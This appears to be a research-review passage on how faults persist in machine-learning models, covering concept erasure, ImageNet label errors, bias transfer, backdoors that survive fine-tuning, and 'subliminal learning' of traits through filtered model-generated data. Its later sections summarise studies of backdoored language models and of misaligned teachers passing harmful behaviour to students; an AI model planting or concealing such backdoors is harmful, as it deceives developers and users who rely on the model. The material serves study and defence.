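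Retraining a model without particular images removes their influence, but not necessarily the model's ability to make similar ones. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates these two aims. A model that has seen a hundred circles and forgets two of them will still recognize circles. To remove the concept, a developer would have to find every example of it.

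A model trained on a cleaned dataset may still be able to generate abuse images, because image generators combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could generate blond people in glasses. They used this harmless pair to stand in for children and adult pornography. Removing adult material as well, as the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B mostly does, addresses this risk more directly than removing 2,236 links.

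### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning tries to get the result of retraining by editing the finished model. If *A* is the training method, *D* the full dataset and *S* the examples to forget, the aim is a procedure *U* for which

*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ≈ *A*(*D* without *S*).

The right-hand side is the model that retraining would have given. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that someone who has only the finished model and *S*, without the rest of *D*, can't always reach it. For example, suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 9 whether it was trained on 2, 5 and 9 or on 2, 8 and 9. If it has to forget the 9, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, and its owner can't tell from the stored number which is right. With abuse images, the owner usually can't even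 have *S*, because developers generally aren't allowed to possess the material.

Many methods for image generators avoid this difficulty by working from a written description of the concept. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested 17 variants that were meant to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how much nudity each removed, and how well the model could still follow harmless prompts about colours, positions and numbers of objects. They also rewrote the nudity prompts to be harmless, such as "a man" for "a naked man", and scored the results. Five of the variants show the range:

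| Method | Nudity removed | Change in score on harmless prompts | Change in score on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59% | +0.4% | −2.9% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping the model useful, and *eval-unlearn* (2026), a comparison of twelve techniques, also found one. But the trade-off is less severe for some methods. ResAlign-u and ACE removed almost all the nudity and did little damage elsewhere, except on prompts close to the erased concept. The test of removal used only 200 prompts, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that no prompt could produce nudity. Kale and colleagues warn that specially designed prompts can bring erased concepts back, and that these methods offer only probabilistic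 guarantees.

A model can also pass such tests and still differ from one retrained without the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared small image classifiers made to forget one of ten classes with classifiers retrained without that class. After a method called SCRUB, a classifier got none of the forgotten class right and 99% of the rest. But its internal representation of the forgotten images scored only 0.52 for similarity to the retrained models, where 1 means identical, while the retrained models averaged 0.80 among themselves. Differences like this made it easier to restore the forgotten class by training on a few of its images.

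An erased concept may return without any attack. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that ordinary fine-tuning, for example to teach an image generator a new subject, can weaken or reverse the erasure. Their method leaves alone the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to preserve and makes the erasure last longer. Developers can't control what others do to a repaired model once it is published, so they would need to test whether the repair survives the fine-tuning that users are likely to try.

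## ImageNet labels and features in later image classifiers

Fine-tuning can undo the repair of an image generator, but it doesn't reliably remove the faults a model started with. Researchers have tested this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "tennis ball" and "barbershop". Developers use the labels on its 50,000 validation images as a benchmark, so wrong labels can lead them to choose the wrong model. They also start from models that somebody else trained on ImageNet and adapt those models' internal features to new tasks, such as telling diseased leaves from healthy ones. The finished classifier can contain associations learned from ImageNet photographs, even if its developer never looked at them.

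### Finding wrong labels

Checking 50,000 labels by hand is slow. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had a program choose which labels people should check, in ImageNet and nine other datasets. The program used a model's predictions for examples the model had not seen in training. For each example it computed

margin = (probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other label).

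If the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.05 and "cheetah" 0.90 for an image labelled "tiger", the margin is −0.85 and the label is suspect. The program also estimated how often each class is mistaken for each of the others, and used those estimates to set the number of examples to flag.

Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged example and said whether it showed the given class, the program's suggestion, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample. A given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

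| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

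These rates are too low because they leave out errors that the program didn't flag. For ImageNet, experts reviewed a further sample, spending 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowdworkers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged labels, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the given label was right and the picture also showed something from another class. Leaving out such pictures lowers the estimate to about 11%.

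### When the best model changes

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it changed the ranking a great deal on the 1,428 images where the crowdworkers had agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th when the corrected labels were used, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning systematic mistakes in the labels, and so get credit for repeating them.

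How much this matters depends on the share of mislabelled images in the test. Let *N* be that share, *c* a model's accuracy on those images after correction, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. Then

corrected accuracy = *Nc* + (1 − *N*)*b*.

In an invented example, a large model correctly classifies 80% of the correctly labelled test images and 50% of the mislabelled ones, judged against corrected labels. A small model correctly classifies 78% and 70%. If 3% of the images are mislabelled, the large model is more accurate overall, by 79.1% to 77.8%. If 10% are mislabelled, the small model is more accurate, by 77.2% to 77.0%. The share for ImageNet was 2.9%, and when Northcutt and colleagues raised it to 9% by removing correctly labelled images, ResNet-18 became more accurate than the larger ResNet-50. A company's own test data may well have a larger share of mislabelled images than ImageNet,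 since few companies check their labels as carefully as the makers of a famous benchmark.

The method may explain part of the reversal. The program that flagged ImageNet's labels used a ResNet-50, and an image entered the group of 1,428 only if people accepted the class the program proposed. Models that make similar predictions to ResNet-50 would do well on these images for that reason alone, and ResNet-18 has a similar design.

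### Random and systematic errors

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different classifiers. Suppose a delivery company wants to sort photographs of parcels into "damaged" and "intact". It has 1,000 labelled photographs, half of each kind, and 100 of the labels are wrong.

If the 100 errors are random, about nine in ten torn boxes and nine in ten dented ones are still labeled "damaged". A classifier that learns the main pattern will be right about nearly every new parcel. It will score only about 90% on a test with similar random errors, because its right answers won't match the wrong labels.

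Now suppose the labellers didn't count dents as damage and marked all 100 dented boxes "intact". The classifier learns their rule and labels every dented box "intact" too. If the same people labelled the test set, the classifier can score 100% while getting 10% of parcels wrong. Perspective's errors on text in dialect had the same effect on classifiers trained and tested on its labels.

Asking more people helps only with random errors. If each of five labellers independently gets 10% of the photographs wrong, the majority is wrong in

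10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.9% of cases. If all five believe that dents don't count, the majority is still wrong about every dented box. Northcutt and colleagues report that the errors in their datasets were mostly systematic. Random errors can also do harm when a kind of example is rare. If the company has only three photographs of wet boxes, one wrong label is a third of what the classifier has to learn from.

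### Relabelling all 50,000 images

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole ImageNet validation set. Their seven annotators worked on groups of related classes, saw suggestions from several models, and discussed difficult cases. The team had to revise its guidelines and class definitions because new problems kept turning up.

They found about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For 8.3% of all images, the correct label was another ImageNet class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covered 625 of the classes, had put the share of images showing no ImageNet class at about 5%. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The original label usually came from the search query used to find the image, which may not name the most prominent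 object in it.

Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to identify. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A vote by five crowdworkers would probably have kept the wrong label.

The new labels, which accept any class present in the picture, raised the scores of general models most. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a specialized image classifier, stayed at 91%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes a similar result from an earlier relabelling called ReaL, in which many answers previously marked wrong named something in the picture.

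On images with a single class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 did far better overall. This supports the idea that some models do well partly by learning ImageNet's mistakes, and the result doesn't depend on ResNet-50. But Volkov and colleagues warn that the model-generated suggestions may have influenced their annotators, which could favour models similar to those that made the suggestions.

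### Hard images or wrong labels

Other researchers have built new tests from ImageNet's images or classes, often to find pictures that are difficult for current models. Selecting difficult pictures tends to collect wrong labels. Suppose 120 of 1,000 images are mislabelled, and a model classifies 90% of the other 880 correctly, which leaves 88 failures. The model also disagrees with the label on 90 of the mislabelled images, usually because the model is right. A test made only from these 178 apparent failures would have wrong labels on about half its images.

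*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a test of 10,980 images, are wrong, or 44% after a correction for errors that the paper's checks missed. The paper matched 5,646 of the images to their originals in ImageNet, which ReaL's human raters had reviewed. The raters had rejected every class proposed for 39% of these images, compared with 6% for ImageNet as a whole. A model that scores higher on ImageNet-Hard may therefore just be better at reproducing wrong labels.

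Volkov and colleagues looked for label errors in six other derived tests. They took images on which two very different models agreed and counted how often the label contradicted both. This happened for 14.8% of the images in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet with the new labels, the same two models were jointly wrong only 2.6% of the time for the same classes. The researchers attribute the difference to at least 433 wrong labels in ImageNet-A. This assumes the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for a test of difficult pictures.

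### A yellow square on the dogs

A developer can avoid wrong test labels by writing her own, but features are harder to inspect. A network trained on ImageNet turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its features, which respond to things like edges, fur or wheels. The last layer weighs these features to choose one of the 1,000 classes. To build a new classifier, the developer replaces the last layer with one for her own classes. She can then fine-tune the whole network or train only the new layer and leave the features frozen. Training only the new layer takes little computation.

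Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, asked whether developers who carefully clean their own data are safe from biases in the pretrained features. They pasted a small yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18. They then adapted the network to other tasks using pictures without squares. Finally, they pasted the square onto test pictures that each new classifier had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

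With frozen features, the square caused errors across a range of new tasks. With full fine-tuning, it still caused errors, but less often, and several other network designs were more resistant than ResNet-18. Marking only a small share of the dog pictures was enough to produce the effect. Marking more of them made the original model more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the adapted models.

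A simple linear classifier shows why clean data may not help. Each training step changes its weights *w* by

Δ*w* = −η(*p* − *y*)*x*,

where *x* lists the features of a training picture, *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the right answer (0 or 1) and η sets the size of the step. If no training picture contains a yellow square, the entry for "yellow square" in *x* is always 0, so its weight never changes. If the classifier started with a weight of 3 for the square, it still has a weight of 3 after a million clean pictures.

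The remedy is to add squares to the training data, spread evenly over all classes, so that the classifier can learn to ignore them. When Salman and colleagues did this, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but some of it remained when the features were frozen. A developer can use this remedy only if she knows which pattern causes the bias.

### People, fences and tennis balls

Natural biases also persisted after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues trained a model to distinguish dogs from cats using photographs in which dogs, but not cats, tended to appear with people. They then fine-tuned it on 485 photographs of each animal with no people in them. The presence of a person still affected the model's answers, whether its features were frozen or the whole model was fine-tuned.

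Another test started with a model trained to tell old faces from young ones, using the faces of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The model was then fine-tuned on 10,000 faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. It was still more likely to classify a man as old, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

The researchers had deliberately strengthened both of these biases, but they also tested an ordinary ImageNet model. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and a model trained on it tends to answer "chainlink fence" when given a fence pattern. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has no such class. When the researchers laid a fence pattern over CIFAR-10 test pictures, classifiers adapted from the ImageNet model chose one particular class out of the ten far too often, while classifiers trained only on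 CIFAR-10 did not. Yellow circles like tennis balls had a similar effect. Few real photographs have a fence pattern laid over them, so this experiment doesn't show how many errors such biases cause in ordinary use.

Newer image models also rely on misleading cues. *SpurLens* (2025) trained simple classifiers on frozen features from Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both images and text, and found that these classifiers relied on misleading cues about as much as the full model did. The classes with large effects only partly overlapped (correlation 0.25), so the features explain only some of the full model's bias. Correcting only the last layer can also make results worse. On the UrbanCars dataset, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that most methods for reducing bias on frozen CLIP features gave lower accuracy for the worst-served group than no correction.

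### Correcting the developer's own data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They took a model trained to tell men from women, which gave it strongly gendered features, and fine-tuned every layer to recognize 11 other attributes in photographs of faces, with 1,024 pictures for each. For seven of the 11, the fine-tuned model was no more biased than one that started with less gendered features. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased.

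Inheritance was stronger when the trait was closely linked to gender in the new data, when it was hard to see, and when there were few pictures. The choice of starting model stopped mattering at about 512 pictures for earrings, which are fairly easy to see, and at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

The developer could also correct the bias through her own data. In one set of training pictures, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. A classifier built on a popular pretrained model wrongly reported bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of overall performance. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, but overall performance fell slightly.

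Changing a few fine-tuning pictures can also matter more than the choice of base model. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models on 128 pictures to recognize household objects from around the world. When 10% of the pictures came from a geographically varied collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on more varied photographs scored 13.1%. When 20% came from that collection, about 13 more pictures, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%.

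Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because of the frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, but not the experiment with old and young faces, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures. Balanced data may not be enough. Wang and Russakovsky themselves say developers may sometimes have to overcorrect by including more counterexamples than they expect to meet in use.

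### Surgeons and the word "gay"

A study of text classifiers places even more of the blame on the developer's data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for two tasks. One was to guess a person's occupation from an online biography with "he" and "she" removed, and the other was to find toxic comments on Wikipedia, using Perspective's definition of toxicity.

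Changing the base model first made little difference. They reduced its gender bias with a published method, added random noise to its weights, or skipped pretraining altogether. However strongly they applied the published method, the classifier recognized surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as those described as "she". They then estimated how much each source contributed, roughly as

log(classifier's bias) = β₀ + β₁ × (base model's bias) + β₂ × (imbalance in the fine-tuning data) + controls.

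For occupations, a 10% rise in the share of biographies using "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct answers for women relative to men. A large change in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate. The base model mattered more for toxicity than for occupations, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

The base model may still be harmful. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the classifier's bias barely changed. When they removed every comment that mentioned groups such as gay people, the pretrained classifier still rated the single word "gay" as toxic, which it could only have learned in pretraining. Removing the comments worked only for a model with no pretraining. The numbers in the regression also don't capture everything in the data, since a biography with no pronouns may still mention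 that someone is a mother.

A bias that survives rebalancing can come from the rebalanced data itself, not only from the base model. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted training data to weaken misleading links between words and labels. Even models that had never been pretrained still showed strong evidence of bias, so the reweighted data must still have contained some of it.

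Repairing the base model can also reduce bias. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model on one task with a method that penalizes bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without that method. The second classifier was less biased than one built on an untreated model. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because here too fine-tuning changed the bias.

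Some of the disagreement comes from the word "bias". *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes differences in performance between groups of people from reliance on misleading cues. Steed and colleagues measured differences between groups, while Salman and colleagues measured reliance on cues, by adding one and checking whether the answer changed. The two studies are compatible because a classifier can inherit a sensitivity to fence patterns without treating any group of people worse, and can treat a group worse because of the developer's own data. Steed and colleagues also had about 130,000 comments and over 400,000 biographies to fine-tune on, far more than most developers of small classifiers have, and large datasets weaken inheritance.

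### Backdoors after fine-tuning

The fence bias persisted by accident, but an attacker who plants a backdoor in a base model, by poisoning its training text or changing its weights, can try to make it survive users' later changes to the model. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that this is possible for classifiers built on BERT. After ordinary fine-tuning, their most persistent backdoor still worked on 97% to 100% of toxic comments, and the classifier was about as accurate as a clean one. Spam filters were harder to attack, perhaps because spam contains many other obvious signs. When the filter kept its normal accuracy, the trigger got at most 58% of spam through. Faster, rougher fine-tuning weakened the backdoors but didn't remove them.

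*BadEncoder* (2021) planted a backdoor in a pretrained image model, and several classifiers built on it for different tasks inherited the backdoor. Recent models are still vulnerable. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) planted a backdoor in a version of CLIP that still worked 94% of the time after fine-tuning on 30,000 clean images. For language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that simple backdoors mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, with success rates below 30% and often 0% in larger models. A backdoor designed to persist still worked in 99% to 100% of cases. Its success rate fell to 67% in one model when fine-tuning changed all the weights and left out the original task's data, but the model also got worse at that task. Freezing some of the weights preserved both the model's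 skill and the backdoor.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal these problems. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), planting or removing a backdoor changed six language models' scores on three standard benchmarks by at most half a point. Inspecting the base model before fine-tuning may also miss a backdoor, since *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the model.

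Many defences need more computing power than small developers have. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that such developers often train only the last few layers, while most defences assume they can train the whole network. In one test, with poison in the developer's own data and no defence, a simple backdoor worked 92% of the time. Six methods for detecting poisoned pictures left it working 59% to 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose starting with a small set of examples that are very likely clean and gradually adding to it, which is easier than finding every bad example. Their method did better than the 14 they compared it with.

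### When inheritance is strong

| | Stronger inheritance | Weaker inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | Only the last | All |
| Developer's own examples | Hundreds | Many thousands |
| Misleading cue in those examples | Absent, or linked to one class | Spread over all classes |
| What the classifier must detect | Hard to see | Easy to see |
| Origin of the fault | Designed to survive | Accidental |

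These are tendencies, and the model that labeled men as old is an exception to several. They may help explain why sharing a base model only sometimes made classifiers fail together in the experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A developer with 300 photographs and one ordinary computer is likely to freeze the features, because full fine-tuning takes more computation and can go wrong with so few examples. She also has the most to gain from a pretrained model, since a classifier trained from scratch on 300 photographs would probably be poor. Her easiest protection against accidental biases is to collect a few dozen pictures that break the patterns she suspects, such as dogs without people and cats with them. She should use some for training and keep the rest for testing. This won't work against a backdoor, because she doesn't know the trigger,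 so she has to judge the model by where it came from.

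## Hidden traits passed on through model-generated data

A base model can pass on faults through the text it writes as well as through its weights. Developers often train one language model on examples written by another, after filtering out anything unsuitable. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026) that a trait can get through such a filter. They use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to the trait.

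### Owls in a list of numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a standing instruction to love owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and it produced sequences such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the owl instruction.

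After training, the student named its teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Student models picked up harmful behaviour in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers used a "misaligned" teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers its developers don't want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only harmless reasoning that reached the right answer. The student again became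 misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Poor filtering could have explained these results, so Cloud and colleagues searched the data for traces of the traits. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the model would pick up the trait from them. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

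### Why the base model matters

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The patterns in the numbers mainly affect models with closely related weights, so they don't seem to contain a coded message about owls that would work on any model.

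These patterns may come from accidental connections in the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisy model as both teacher and student, made subliminal learning substantially stronger.

A popular base model therefore adds to the risk. If ten developers each train on data written by the other nine developers' models, there are 90 pairs of teacher and student. The teacher and student share a base model in all 90 pairs if every developer builds on the same one, but in only 10 pairs if the developers are spread evenly over five.

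### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start with the same weights. Let Δ*T* be the change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and Δ*S* the change that one very small training step on the teacher's outputs makes to the student. Then

Δ*S* · Δ*T* ≥ 0.

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. This sum is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

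A model with two weights shows how this works. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Teacher and student both start with the weights (0, 0), and training on some task moves the teacher to (2, 1). On the unrelated input (1, −1), the teacher outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and the student outputs 0. A small step to close this gap moves the student to, say, (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight has moved away from the teacher's. But multiplying each of the student's weight changes by the teacher's change in the same weight and adding the results gives 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For a small step, a positive sum means the student's weights are now closer to the teacher's overall. On the input (1, −3), the teacher outputs −1, a similar step from (0, 0) moves the student to (−0.1, 0.3), and the sum is again 0.1.

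With such a simple model, the student's weights would move closer to the teacher's from any starting point. But in networks with hidden layers, two models with different starting weights can use the weight in the same position for different purposes, so matching the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily bring the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

The theorem covers only one training step, and it doesn't establish how far the student will move toward the teacher or whether the trait will show in the student's behaviour.

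### A digit classifier that never saw a digit

The most direct evidence about small classifiers comes from an experiment with the MNIST handwritten digits. The teacher network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns from labelled digits using only the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because all 13 depend on the same hidden layers.

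The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training. It learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training data includes no handwritten digits, no labels and none of the teacher's ten digit outputs, yet it learns to recognize digits.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times. The students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing. On about 78% of training steps, the direction that matched the noise outputs also slightly improved digit recognition. The overlap between the directions for matching outputs and recognizing digits was tiny (an average of 0.0075, where 1 means identical), but it added up over many steps. Removing the overlapping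 part from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that students' results depended on their starting weights. With a slightly different network, students reached 75% when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when they didn't.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that the condition is looser than this suggests. Even with new random hidden layers or a different type of network, the student still learned something about digits if there were enough extra outputs. But the final layers had to match. The student's accuracy stayed at chance when its final layer for the digits was random.

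This limits how far the experiment applies to ordinary fine-tuning, because a developer's new final layer couldn't use hidden knowledge from the teacher straight away. But Brockers and colleagues also found that training on the extra outputs brings the student's hidden features closer to the teacher's. A new layer trained on labelled examples might learn to use those features.

### What content filters miss

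A filter that checks each example can't remove a pattern that exists only across thousands of them. For instance, a model might normally begin 10% of its lists with a number in the 700s, but 11% after someone tells it to love owls. No single list would look odd. Out of 10,000 lists, about 1,100 would begin this way instead of 1,000, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. But a developer could notice it only if she knew how often the model's lists begin this way without the instruction.

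Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much such frequencies matter. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers between answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers matters more in some models.

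Ordinary sentences can carry a trait as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words connected with the animal. Students of a teacher told to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles, under 3 points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

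They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A second check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which seems too few to explain the result. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, though, so small differences in meaning may remain.

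### Mixed evidence across base models

Later studies did find transfer between different base models, but it was usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The table gives the share of such students and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among them:

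| Teacher and student (Pythia, except in the last row) | Students above every comparison | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these results were statistically significant, so a shared base model isn't necessary for transfer. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language in general.

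Sharing a base model with the teacher no longer gave students an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of finished text. The animal preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the preference was partly visible in the training data, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left out the animal names in one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference passed to the larger model.

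Some studies also found traits passing between model families through ordinary text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that follow-up work traced this to subtle cues in the wording, which people and language models can often spot. A better filter might remove those cues.

Even for a single base model, the effect depends on when and how it trains. Tang and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia from different points in pretraining and found that number lists carried preferences only weakly at first, then much more strongly after a sudden rise. The abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference developed separately. One early version passed on preferences better than it acquired them, so a developer who tests only whether a model can pass preferences to a copy of itself may underestimate what it can pass to other models.

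Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common low-cost fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, can make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named cats 3% of the time, about as often as an untrained model. With the smallest add-on, it did so 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues also produced the effect with full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that it depends on LoRA. More data strengthens the trait here because all of it comes from the teacher, whereas more fine-tuning data weakened inherited bias in the ImageNet experiments.

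*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* also found that the effect weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. A trait could therefore go unnoticed in testing and appear in use, or appear in testing but not in use.

### Skills, backdoors and related traits

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal, always using the same base model for teacher and student. A teacher that counted letters with 95% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27% to 60%.

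Another experiment used a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French, the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In this experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Transfer was only partial in all these experiments, but a developer who carefully filters generated data could still inherit part of a backdoor.

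The student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases. In 75% of cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would produce this result in about 97% of cases, so the teacher's trait still influenced which answer gained most. But a developer who tests only for the exact trait she suspects could miss a related one.

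### Searching the weights

Since the data may look harmless, some researchers look for the trait in the trained student model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets that one teacher model generated for different tasks, then compare the changes in its weights. The trait's effect on the weights should be nearly the same across datasets, while the task's effect varies.

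The method roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance. In an invented example with three datasets, a trait's effect is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a useful skill's effect is 2, 6 and 10. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1. Dividing by the variances, about 0.0067 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill, gives the trait a score of 150 and the skill a score of about 0.6.

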